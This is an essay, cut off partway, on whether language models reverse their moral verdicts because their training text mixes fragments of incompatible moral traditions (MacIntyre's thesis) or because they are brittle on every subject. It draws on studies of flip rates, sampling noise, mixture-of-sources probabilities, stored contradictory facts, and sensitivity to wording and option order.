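# Do language models contradict themselves on moral questions because of conflicting moral sources or because of general brittleness?

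## The fragmentation thesis and its application to language models

People ask large language models moral questions, often about their own lives, and a model usually answers with a verdict, which may be a judgment such as "wrong" or "permissible" or a finding about who was at fault. A model can give opposite verdicts on the same case when only the wording, the order of the text or the narrator changes. One explanation is that models learn from text containing fragments of several incompatible moral traditions. Another is that models are brittle on all subjects, including morality.

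*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who suffers badly from anxiety after caffeine, asked for an earl grey. The narrator asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. The post ends by asking whether the narrator was wrong to question her decision. Three of the four models in the study (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) answered that no one was at fault. The researchers then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" and left the details of the conflict unchanged. All three models now blamed the narrator. Claude called the narrator "paternalistic", and DeepSeek said the narrator had failed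 to respect the girlfriend's autonomy.

The new sentence does add a little information. Someone who is sure of being in the right may be a little less sympathetic than someone who wonders, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva class the edit as a persuasion cue, to which some response might be reasonable. In a cleaner test, they retold each story in the third person without changing the conflict, and 27.3% of verdicts changed.

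The fragmentation hypothesis explains a case like this one as a conflict between moral vocabularies. Care for a partner's health belongs to one and respect for her autonomy to another. The training text contains plenty of both but doesn't settle which should take priority, so a small change in the prompt is enough to change the model's answer. The rival explanation is generic non-robustness, the tendency of a model to change its answer when irrelevant features of the prompt change, whatever the subject. If that fully explains the tea case, we can learn something from it about language models but nothing in particular about morality. Both causes could be at work at once, which is part of what makes the question hard.

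### Training, verdicts and noise

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model will continue a sermon as a sermon and a utilitarian pamphlet as a utilitarian pamphlet, because predicting text requires it to match the text so far. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it has a fairly steady character and manner.

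Even then the model's direct output is a set of probabilities, and software draws the next token from them at random. This is the main reason the same prompt can produce a different answer on a second run. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.4, the setting in the tea study, it raises each probability to the power 1/0.4 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a 55–45 split between two verdicts becomes about 62–38. A rerun will still often produce the less likely verdict. A temperature of zero removes the deliberate randomness, though rounding differences in the hardware can occasionally change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely.

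To measure instability, experimenters use a perturbation, a change to the prompt that they intend to leave the correct or warranted answer the same. The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict then changes, or flips. A flip rate means little without a noise floor, the share of items on which the verdict changes when experimenters rerun the identical prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered case three times. GPT-4.1 gave three identical verdicts in 96.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%, so their noise floors were about 4% and 13%. Surface edits, such as changing the weather or cutting a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, which the researchers treat as within the noise. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%, well above it.

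The comparison for surface edits probably makes the models look slightly less sensitive to those edits than they are. A case counts towards the noise floor if any one of three runs disagrees with the others, whereas a flip compares a single new run with the majority of the three. If a model gives a minority verdict on a case one time in twenty, three runs will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from their majority only about 6% of the time. The published floor is therefore higher than the rate of flips expected by chance, and some of the 7.5% may be a real effect of the edits.

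### MacIntyre's argument

The idea of a fragmented morality comes from the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), whose *After Virtue* (1981) opens with a science fiction story. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and a Know-Nothing government abolishes the teaching of science. Generations later people try to revive it, but they have only half-chapters, charred pages, and instruments whose use nobody remembers. They all believe they are doing science, but they argue over relativity and phlogiston (a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off) with only a partial grasp of either, and their children chant theorems of Euclid.

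People in this world still use words like "neutrino" and "mass" in fairly orderly ways, but they have lost the body of theory and practice that once gave a reason for using the words one way and not another. When they disagree, they reach rival premises for which no one can offer further argument. The fragmentation thesis is MacIntyre's hypothesis that moral language in the actual modern world is in the same condition.

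For MacIntyre, the catastrophe in the moral case was the loss of the idea of a human purpose. The older scheme, as an essay on the book in Church Life Journal summarises it, centred on Aristotle and contained an account of human beings as they happen to be, an account of what they could become if they fulfilled their purpose, and rules for getting from one condition to the other. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the purpose but kept many of the rules, about promises, truth-telling and faithfulness in marriage, and looked for a new basis for them in reason, desire or choice. MacIntyre thinks they were bound to fail, because the rules had made sense only as a way to fulfil a purpose the philosophers no longer believed in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* recounts his comparison with Polynesian islanders who told European visitors that certain acts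 were taboo but could no longer explain why.

MacIntyre's evidence is three debates that were familiar in 1981 and continue today. In the debate about war, one side argues that a just war must do more good than harm and must spare the innocent, that no modern war can meet these conditions, and that we should therefore all be pacifists. Another side replies that only visible readiness to fight deters aggressors. A third condemns wars between great powers but defends wars that free oppressed peoples. The debate about abortion sets a woman's right over her own body against two arguments. One is that I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, so I cannot consistently grant a general right to abortion. The other is that an embryo is an innocent human individual, so killing it is murder. The third debate concerns health care and schooling. One side argues that justice demands equal opportunity,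 so the state should provide both and private provision should be abolished. The other argues that people are free to make what contracts they like, so doctors, patients, teachers and parents should deal with one another as they choose, without even licensing requirements.

MacIntyre finds three features in all of these disputes. The first is that the rival premises are incommensurable. Each argument is valid, or easily made so, but one starts from innocence and another from survival, or one from equality and another from liberty, and the disputants share no further standard for weighing these starting points. They can trace their conclusions back to premises, but they can only assert the premises themselves. The essay *how can traditions be commensurable* (2018) explains that the term "incommensurable" comes largely from Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science and means lacking a common measure.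 Incommensurability need not be permanent. On MacIntyre's later view, a tradition can run into a crisis by its own standards, and a rival may then explain the failure better than the tradition itself can.

The arguments are also impersonal in form. People in these debates appeal to justice, rights or duty, as though these bound everyone regardless of what they want. MacIntyre points out that this is odd if no shared standard exists.

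Finally, the concepts have different historical origins. The pacifist's concept of justice goes back to Aristotle's account of the virtues, while the case for deterrence goes back to Machiavelli through Clausewitz and Bismarck. In the abortion debate, the concept of rights comes from Locke, the test of consistency from Kant and the moral law from Aquinas. The egalitarian argument on health care goes back to Rousseau and the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, and the opposing argument to Adam Smith. Each of these concepts once belonged to a larger body of theory and practice, but modern speakers use them together without that context.

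Two details of the thesis matter for applying it to language models. First, MacIntyre's sample debates are between people who may each be perfectly consistent, such as a pacifist and a believer in deterrence. Applying the thesis to a single person is a further step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that someone without shared standards cannot win the argument with himself either, so his commitments are arbitrary and easy to revise when convenient. Second, fragmentation can be hard to see. In MacIntyre's imagined world, everything people say conforms to "certain canons of consistency and coherence", and he adds that a philosopher who merely described their current usage would never detect the disorder. So a fragmented language does not have to produce obvious contradictions, and a speaker may contradict himself for other reasons.

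### Disagreement, pluralism and fragmentation

Moral disagreement alone does not show that morality is fragmented, because people can disagree while sharing a standard for settling the dispute. Two historians may dispute the cause of a war but agree on what sort of document would decide it. If all moral disagreement counted as fragmentation, the hypothesis about models would be almost trivially true. The essay in *Church Life Journal* points out that premodern moralists quarrelled constantly, and that Aquinas built his *Summa Theologiae* out of objections and replies. But they could reason through a dispute because they broadly agreed that how to live depended on what human beings are for and on what God is like. MacIntyre complains that modern disputants lack any background of that kind.

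Value pluralists, of whom Isaiah Berlin is the best known, hold instead that values themselves conflict. Liberty and equality, for example, are both good, but sometimes more of one means less of the other. If pluralists are right, repairing our moral language would not remove the conflict. Some philosophers go further and doubt that moral truths form a consistent system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many readers would give MacIntyre a similar answer, that moral debates are endless by nature. It reports that he treats this answer as a form of emotivism, the doctrine that moral judgments only express preferences. That reply seems too quick against pluralists, who can believe that the competing values are real.

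The three explanations predict different patterns of reversal in a language model. If ordinary disagreement in the training text is enough to cause reversals, they should appear on any contested question, including questions about history or film. If pluralism is right, a model trained only on the writings of one intact tradition would still waver on hard cases, because real goods conflict in them. If the fragmentation thesis is right, reversals should occur together with a switch from one moral vocabulary to another, and they should be rarer when the training text comes from a tradition with its own standards for ranking competing claims.

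### The hypothesis, premise by premise

No published work appears to state the fragmentation hypothesis in full. Its closest relative is *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023), which describes models as "microcosms of the social totality". The idea is that a model retains the history and variety of the material from which a society has made its concepts, moral ones included, and that alignment (the part of post-training meant to give a model acceptable values) chisels existing moral systems away. To get from there to contradictory verdicts takes some reconstruction. The argument needs four premises:

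1. The culture's moral language is fragmented: it consists of remnants of traditions that share no standard for weighing one against another.
2. The text on which developers train models records that language, remnants and all.
3. Training preserves the conflict. The model neither blends the rival standards into one nor drops all but one of them.
4. The conflict causes the contradictory verdicts. When an irrelevant change flips a verdict, it does so by moving the model from one moral source (a body of text that judges conduct by one set of standards, such as a religious, rights-based or utilitarian literature) to another.

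No experiment on a model could establish that the culture is fragmented. The evidence is historical and sociological, and most of it can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that American opinion on legal abortion has hardly moved since 1973, a stalemate that both MacIntyre and a pluralist would expect. Treating a model's contradictions as a sign of a fragmented culture would also be circular unless the rest of the argument already had independent support.

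Surveys of the training text could test whether it records the fragments, but the text is probably biased. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that mostly English training text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and *LLMs grasp morality in concept* adds that cultures with strong oral traditions and few digital records are overshadowed by others. This bias does limited damage to the hypothesis because MacIntyre was diagnosing the modern West, so a corpus dominated by Western argument would contain the mixture of Locke, Kant and Aquinas that he described.

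Researchers have begun to examine whether training preserves the conflict inside the model. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on openly available models. Linear probes are simple classifiers used to find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. Each of the six probes covered one category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A comparison with matched non-moral concepts indicated that the overlap was specific to morality. The arrangement formed early in pretraining and reflected the statistics of the text. Reblitz-Richardson concludes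 that the models represent moral tension rather than a judgment that has already resolved it.

This only roughly matches what the third premise requires, because moral foundations are kinds of concern, while a MacIntyrean tradition is a way of ordering them. A Thomist has views about care, fairness, authority and sanctity, so a model of a single Thomist would presumably also represent the four separately. Probes for whole traditions, and for whether the model has any way of ranking them, would test the premise more directly. If alignment in post-training does remove moral systems, the premise might hold for base models but fail for the assistants that people consult, which are also the kind of model that reversed its answers in the tea example.

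The thesis depends most on its causal premise, which has the least direct support. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023) gave models a moral dilemma with lists of values from different moral perspectives and asked which perspective justified the model's answer. Two versions of GPT-3.5 were more likely to call an immoral act moral when the prompt presented it as a religious action. A cue from one moral source therefore changed the verdict, as the hypothesis requires. But calling an act religious is a relevant edit, and a generally brittle model might respond to any prominent label. The study also found that models strongly favoured the Western perspective, which fits poorly with the idea that the competing sources are evenly matched. It also notes that moral theories often agree on whether an act is permissible and differ only over why, so a model could contain many conflicting sources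 and still have no reason to change its verdict in most cases.

The reasons that models give are weak evidence that they have switched between moral sources. After the edit to the tea story, the models talked about boundaries and autonomy, which is the language of one moral source. But the standard prompt in that study asked for the verdict before the explanation, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that such explanations may be rationalisations of a verdict already given. Better evidence would come from changing the moral sources in the training text and measuring the flip rate, or from checking whether moral verdicts flip more often than comparable verdicts on other subjects. Without such evidence, the causal premise remains unsettled even if all the earlier premises are true. A model could have absorbed all the conflicts in Western ethics and still change its verdict on the tea story because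 of general brittleness, which also makes it get a sum wrong when someone adds an irrelevant sentence.

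## How conflicting training text could produce contradictory verdicts

If conflicting moral sources cause the contradictions, a small edit to a prompt must somehow move a model from one body of moral text to another. The most plausible mechanism comes from the prediction task. A base model has to match the text so far, which is its only evidence of what it is continuing. A prompt therefore both asks a question and provides evidence about what kind of author might be writing.

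*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy encyclopedia to show how training on conflicting text can produce a model that contradicts itself. The encyclopedia has equal numbers of three types of author. A-authors believe one set of propositions, B-authors believe another, and O-authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that a single, unnamed author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles and trained a small neural network to predict them. The articles that the network then wrote contradicted one another, as the originals did, but 31% were consistent with an A-author and 33% with a B-author. The remaining 36% required an O-author. Although the network was trained without any information about author types, a simple classifier applied to its internal state halfway through an article identified the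 type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a network like this to have its own belief about a disputed proposition. It can imitate several authors, and which one it imitates depends on the text so far.

Some real text has the same structure. Andreas gives the example of product reviews, which often disagree with each other about whether a product is good but are mostly consistent internally. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, although the network was not trained on star ratings. Holding that unit at an extreme value made the network write praise or complaint. Nothing in these findings is specific to morality,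 so a mechanism based on them should apply to opinions about products as well as to moral questions such as euthanasia.

Under the fragmentation hypothesis, where contradictions appear should depend on whether individual authors are consistent. If moral text comes mainly from consistent partisans, a model trained on it should contradict itself between conversations, when different prompts suggest different authors, and stay fairly consistent within each one. If it comes mainly from people who mix the language of rights with the language of outcomes, the model has learned that one author may well use both, and contradictions should also appear within a single answer. MacIntyre's sample debates are between consistent partisans, but his thesis, applied to a single speaker, describes someone who mixes the two languages.

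### The mixture formula

Put moral sources in place of the A- and B-authors, and the probability that a model gives a particular verdict becomes a weighted average:

p(verdict | prompt) = Σ p(source | prompt) × p(verdict | prompt, source)

The sum runs over all the sources. The first factor is the source's weight, which is the probability, given the prompt, that the model is continuing that kind of text. The second is the probability of the verdict in text from that source.

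Suppose a man secretly read his adult sister's messages to stop her from sending her savings to a swindler, and he asks a model whether this was wrong. In rights-based text, the probability of "wrong" is 0.9, because the sister has a right to privacy. In consequence-based text, it is 0.2, because she kept her money. If the prompt gives the rights-based source a weight of 0.7 and the consequence-based source 0.3, the overall probability of "wrong" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With the weights reversed, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the more likely verdict changes even though the probability within each source stays the same.

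"Wrong" stops being the leading verdict once the weight of the rights-based source falls below 3/7 (about 0.43), or odds of 3 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a new phrase multiplies the odds between two sources by how much more common the phrase is in one than in the other. Moving from odds of 7 to 3 in favour of rights to odds of 3 to 4 takes a factor of about 3.1. In a model that tracked its sources perfectly, a single phrase a little over three times as common in consequence-based writing as in rights-based writing would therefore be enough to displace "wrong". An edit of a few words can easily introduce such a phrase without the experimenter noticing.

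The same mixture also produces noise. With a probability of 0.69 on "wrong" and a temperature of 1, the model would answer "not wrong" on 31% of reruns of the identical prompt. If it writes its reasons first, chance enters earlier, when it samples those reasons. An opening sentence about privacy is evidence of a rights-based text, so it raises that source's weight for everything that follows, and by the end the model will appear much more confident in its verdict than 0.69. Source conflict should therefore raise the noise floor as well as the flip rate, so subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate may remove part of the effect.

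The formula holds for any model and any way of dividing up the training text, so the empirical question is which factor changes when an irrelevant edit flips a verdict. If the source explanation is right, the weights change. In a generally brittle model, the weights could stay at 0.7 and 0.3 while the probability of "wrong" under each source changes. For example, if a stray detail cut the rights-based probability of "wrong" from 0.9 to 0.55, the total would fall to 0.445 and the verdict would flip. Either change can produce the same verdict, so the verdict alone can't show which one occurred.

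### How far prompts shift the weights

Language models represent something about the likely author based on how a question reads. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions that invite popular misconceptions. A classifier using only the model's internal state at the end of the question predicted better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. Training Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers cut it to 10%. Because the questions had no facts in common, Joshi and colleagues infer that training on true answers shifted the model towards a reliable kind of author on every topic at once.

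Post-training could do the same to moral sources. If developers reward one kind of moral answer consistently enough, one source's weight may end up so close to 1 that no ordinary edit brings it near the tipping point. The assistant would then rely almost entirely on that source, even though the base model it was built from draws on several.

Joshi and colleagues also ran an experiment with invented arithmetic, in which each operator had a true and a false meaning (addition and subtraction, say) and each equation was labelled with the "agent" who wrote it. When some agents were right about nearly every operator and others wrong about nearly every one, a small network could predict how an agent would use an operator it had not seen that agent use before. When each agent was right about a different handful of operators, the network's predictions became erratic. So a cue can lead a model to draw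 on a particular source only if that source's writing has patterns that recur from topic to topic. Natural-law writing probably has such patterns, but scattered remnants of it might not. This is a problem for the fragmentation hypothesis, because a cue has less to pick out the more thoroughly a tradition has broken up.

There is also some evidence that prompts matter less than the formula suggests. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, one in newspaper style and the other in the style of a novel. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9% of the time. Li and colleagues then rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, which should have shifted weight towards the novel version, but the model still preferred the newspaper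 version 64.8% of the time. That average includes a sharp fall in the preference for birth dates and a rise for university subjects, and a short test sentence is a weak clue. Still, the model seems to have learned a ranking of sources that didn't depend on the style of the test sentences.

Explicit source labels have more effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models prompts containing conflicting claims, each attributed to an invented source. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. This suggests that naming a moral tradition in a prompt should affect the answer more than faintly echoing its prose, and that repeating a consideration may matter as much as either.

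### How models store two incompatible facts

The mixture idea also holds only if training leaves both sides of a conflict intact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested this for facts by planting contradictions in training text and then looking for them inside the trained models. They wrote Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people, and for 1,000 of them they added a second biography that changed the university or the employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The nonsense names ensured that no model had seen these facts before. They trained four small open models, with between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies, and trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory ones.

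When a prompt stopped just before the disputed name, the conflicted models gave the second biography's version about half the time. To see how this happened, Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a network's internal state after each layer into the answer it would give if processing stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty fell similarly in both twins until about layer 40. It then kept falling in the clean twin but rose again in the conflicted model as probability moved to rival answers. The other three models showed a similar pattern, with the conflict appearing only in the last few layers.

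They then replaced the activity of a single attention layer (a part of the network that moves information between positions in the text) with the clean twin's activity. This switched the answer back to the first biography in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Targeting individual heads, the components that operate in parallel within each attention layer, was more precise and worked better. Amplifying the 30 heads that most strongly promoted the first answer switched the output in 84% to 99% of cases.

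If models had a general mechanism for resolving contradictions, the same attention heads should have mattered for different people. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that were important in at least half of the cases, but intervening on only those heads had a modest effect. They suggest that separate circuits hold the competing facts, and that the answer depends on which circuit the prompt activates more strongly. They don't regard this as settled, because their search was coarse and left out the feed-forward component of each layer, which earlier work had linked to factual recall.

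For planted facts, then, the model keeps both claims after training instead of blending them or overwriting one. This supports the third premise of the fragmentation hypothesis, and the finding that the prompt determines which claim the model gives is consistent with the causal premise. But both biographies of Niels Cavalli came from the same pool of templates rather than from different kinds of author, so the experiment doesn't show whether a cue to one kind of author brings out one of the answers.

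The results were also less clear when Pham and colleagues repeated the work on real facts, using a dataset that includes changing and disputed facts and planting a counterfactual version of each. The same amplification succeeded in only 48% to 78% of cases, and fewer heads favoured one answer exclusively. Moral conflicts are probably even harder to separate, because every moral source uses the word "wrong", whereas the name "Ukopnwm" appears in only one of Niels Cavalli's two biographies.

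The experiment is also a problem for anyone who thinks contradictory storage is peculiar to morality. Models apparently do it with universities.

### Queloz's argument that moral text is harder to correct

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz gives a reason to still expect a difference between factual and moral questions. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies don't fit. If so, a model trained on text with errors could in principle use that web to correct them. Queloz accepts this for facts but doubts it for values.

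In Queloz's argument, truths form a system only if they are consistent, meaning free of contradiction, and coherent, meaning that they support one another, so that some can be inferred from others. In an example Queloz borrows from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid holds a single x, which is not in the top row, not in the bottom row, not in the second column and not in the third. Someone who is missing the last of these facts can still infer it from the others if they also know that the x is not in the middle square of the third column.

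A learner can therefore fill gaps in its text by inference, as with the grid. It can also correct errors, because a false claim has implications, and eventually one of them conflicts with something well established. Queloz compares this to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story may be perfectly consistent, but it eventually conflicts with the rest of the evidence.

The next premise is value pluralism. If values really conflict and are incommensurable, truths about them need not form a system. Queloz quotes Thomas Nagel, who holds that truths in science, mathematics or history have to fit together, but that "our evaluative beliefs are not part of the attempt to describe a single world". Someone who finds that two of his beliefs about geography conflict concludes that one is false and drops it. But if he finds that he ought to keep a promise and also ought to break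 it to help a friend, he need not conclude that either belief is false. He decides which obligation matters more and regrets not meeting the other.

Queloz concludes that, to the extent that values are unsystematic, models can't use systematic connections between values to fill gaps or correct errors in what they learn about them. The qualification matters because he assumes pluralism and does not try to prove it. He also doesn't discuss flip rates. Connecting his argument to contradictory verdicts requires adding that a model can work towards a single answer when factual texts conflict, but keeps both answers when moral texts conflict, so that the prompt determines which one it gives. That addition is natural, and it would fit the view of MacIntyre, whom Queloz cites when describing the normative landscape as a historical deposit of different traditions. But it assumes that training makes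 use of how factual truths support one another, which Queloz thinks current training does only to a limited extent.

### Whether training uses mutual support

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) comes close to testing this assumption. He trained small networks from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probabilities a network gave to the correct solution and every possible wrong one, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A network that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

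When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, a network of 86 million parameters preferred the correct ones in 59.0% of comparisons, and smaller networks trained on the same text showed no preference for them. When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, the correct ones were preferred in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, slightly below half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Larger networks, up to about 3 billion parameters, stayed at 50%. Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo" throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, and again found no preference for the truth. When the false rule was more common than the true one, the network preferred the more common rule. With 80% of the solutions following the false rule, it preferred the false version in 90% of comparisons. The truth was preferred over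 one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify.

So training modestly favored consistent claims, whether or not they were true. A worked-out moral tradition is much more like a consistent rule than a random mistake, so on these results both Thomism and utilitarianism should survive training, each with a weight that reflects how much text it contributed. But a consistent factual error should survive too, so the contrast between facts and values looks weaker in practice than in Queloz's argument.

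Queloz can fairly reply that Krestnikov's networks were trained only on data in which the false rule had exactly as much support as the true one. In a real training corpus, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with invoices, recipes and engineering manuals. A model needs independent evidence of this kind to identify the false rule, and Krestnikov's training data contained none.

In experiments, the amount of support each side of a conflict receives affects which side a model favours. Li and colleagues also attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added other texts that backed one group or the other. With equal backing, the model favoured neither group. With unequal backing, it favoured the better-supported group, even for people the extra texts didn't mention. Giving the novels nine times as much backing as the newspapers reversed the model's original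 preference for newspaper style. This is support by repetition, though, which is cruder than the inferential support Queloz has in mind.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, come closer to the inferential kind. They collected 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, and kept those that a model answered correctly every time they asked. Then they put misleading material in the prompt, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points on facts whose related facts it knew poorly, and still fell by 16.0 points on those whose related facts it knew well. Three other models showed gaps of about 10 points in the same direction. Knowing the related facts may partly reflect how common the topic is in the training text, so the comparison doesn't prove that support is the cause.

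Still, if isolated beliefs change more easily, moral verdicts could be less stable than factual ones simply because they are more isolated, without any model switching from one moral source to another. Queloz's argument would then explain extra instability on moral questions without relying on MacIntyre.

One might instead argue that moral claims do support one another. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used an algorithm that labels moral cases without any human answers, by searching for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model itself. On two standard moral benchmarks, these labels scored higher than the answers of all the base models and chatbots in the comparison. Models trained on the labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels. Many moral judgments therefore do predict one another,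 which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's values are just unconnected fragments. The result is easier to reconcile with pluralism, because benchmarks need an answer key and so favour cases on which most people agree, and pluralists expect agreement in those cases and look for conflict in the hard ones.

Another difficulty is that the argument seems to apply to taste as much as to morality. Nagel's remark is about evaluative beliefs in general. That a film is witty doesn't imply that it is good, critics disagree about what to value, and there is no common measure for weighing wit against suspense. If missing support makes moral verdicts unstable, it should make verdicts on films unstable too. Moral conflicts often force a choice, while a critic can call a film both beautiful and dull, but this difference concerns what people have to do about a conflict. It gives a model no more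 help in correcting text about films than in correcting text about promises. Queloz's argument therefore predicts a divide between factual and evaluative questions, and a divide between morality and everything else would need a further argument.

### What the source explanation predicts

The mixture formula is more specific than Queloz's argument, and it leads to predictions that don't follow, or follow less strongly, from general brittleness.

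If conflicting training text causes the contradictions, an edit that brings in the vocabulary or genre of a moral tradition should change more verdicts than an equally large edit that doesn't, such as a few typing errors. The Reddit study loosely fits this prediction, since changes in point of view flipped far more verdicts than surface edits did, and a first-person confession belongs to a different genre from a third-person report. But almost any edit can be read as a cue to some moral source after the fact, so researchers can test the prediction only if they decide which edits point to which source before they see the verdicts.

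Those flips should also run in a predictable direction. In the formula, a change in the probability of a verdict equals the change in a source's weight multiplied by the difference between the two sources' probabilities. The same cue should therefore push different cases in opposite directions, and where the sources agree it should do almost nothing. With invented probabilities of "wrong", three cases would come out like this:

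| Case | Rights-based source | Consequence-based source | Result with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Result with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sister's messages to save her money | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Refusing a small sum that would save a stranger's life | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Robbing a stranger for fun | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Brittleness alone gives no reason to expect this pattern. A brittle model might flip at random or always lean the same way, for instance towards whichever option comes first. Experimenters could estimate the middle columns by asking a model to answer explicitly from each point of view, then check whether subtler cues shift its ordinary verdicts as the formula requires. Of the four predictions, this one seems the hardest to explain by brittleness.

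The third row also implies that flips should cluster on contested questions, where the people and texts a model learned from disagree. General brittleness predicts much the same thing, because models tend to be nearly undecided where their texts disagree, and a nearly undecided model will change its answer at any slight push. A sharper test compares two questions on which the model is equally close to undecided, one because moral sources conflict and the other because the story leaves out an important fact. If conflicting sources cause the flips, a cue to one of those sources should shift the model's answer more on the first question than on the second.

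Finally, if a model learned "wrong" from rights-based text and "permissible" from consequence-based text, for example, the kind of justification it gives should change along with its verdict. The best evidence so far goes against this prediction. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on moral dilemmas in six languages. The language of a prompt should be a strong cue to a source, since Hindi and English moral writing draw on different traditions. The verdicts differed substantially between languages, but the ethical frameworks in the justifications were largely the same.

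The study also traced one model's answers to phrases in its training text and found that answers in each language mostly matched documents in the same language. This is weak evidence that the model switches sources, because the tracing tool searches for identical phrases, and a Chinese answer can hardly share a phrase with an English document. A defender of the source explanation could reply that post-training teaches assistants a single way of explaining themselves, which hides whatever produced the verdict. If so, the justifications that finished assistants give can't support the source explanation either, and a proper test of the prediction requires base models.

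## General brittleness and its size on arithmetic, factual and aesthetic questions

The alternative to conflicting moral sources is general brittleness. Language models change their answers for several reasons that apply to any subject, and researchers have observed this on questions about theorems, diagnoses, flight prices and baby names. How much of the moral instability these causes could explain depends partly on how large their effects are on non-moral questions.

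### Chance, wording and layout

Random sampling alone can reverse an answer. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured the effect by running the same tasks repeatedly and calculating the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores, out of 100. When GPT-4o received the whole task in one message, the gap was 17.8 points at a temperature of 1 and 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.

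Lowering the temperature doesn't remove inconsistencies caused by wording, because nothing in training forces a model to give the same answer to two phrasings of a question. Nothing forces it to rate two phrasings of the same answer equally either. A model trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese will favor *ônibus* over *autocarro* as the word for a bus, even when both are correct.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated this effect by training one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. They tested both on school science questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the exact words of each option, which is a common method. The smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When the two models wrote out their own answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%,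 so the gap apparently came from the wording of the options. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised the smallest English model's accuracy by about 8 points, and doing the same to only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. These figures overstate the effect of an ordinary rewording, because the method uses the most probable of several paraphrases. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to phrasing.

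Layout can affect a model's answers as much as wording does. Janeiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting changes that no human reader would think relevant shifted accuracy by 76 points in the worst case.

### Order, labels and leading questions

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer even when the wording stays the same. Models tend to favour particular option letters, such as "A", whatever answer the letter stands for. The likely reason is that the model assigns some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content, and this adds to its assessment of the options themselves.

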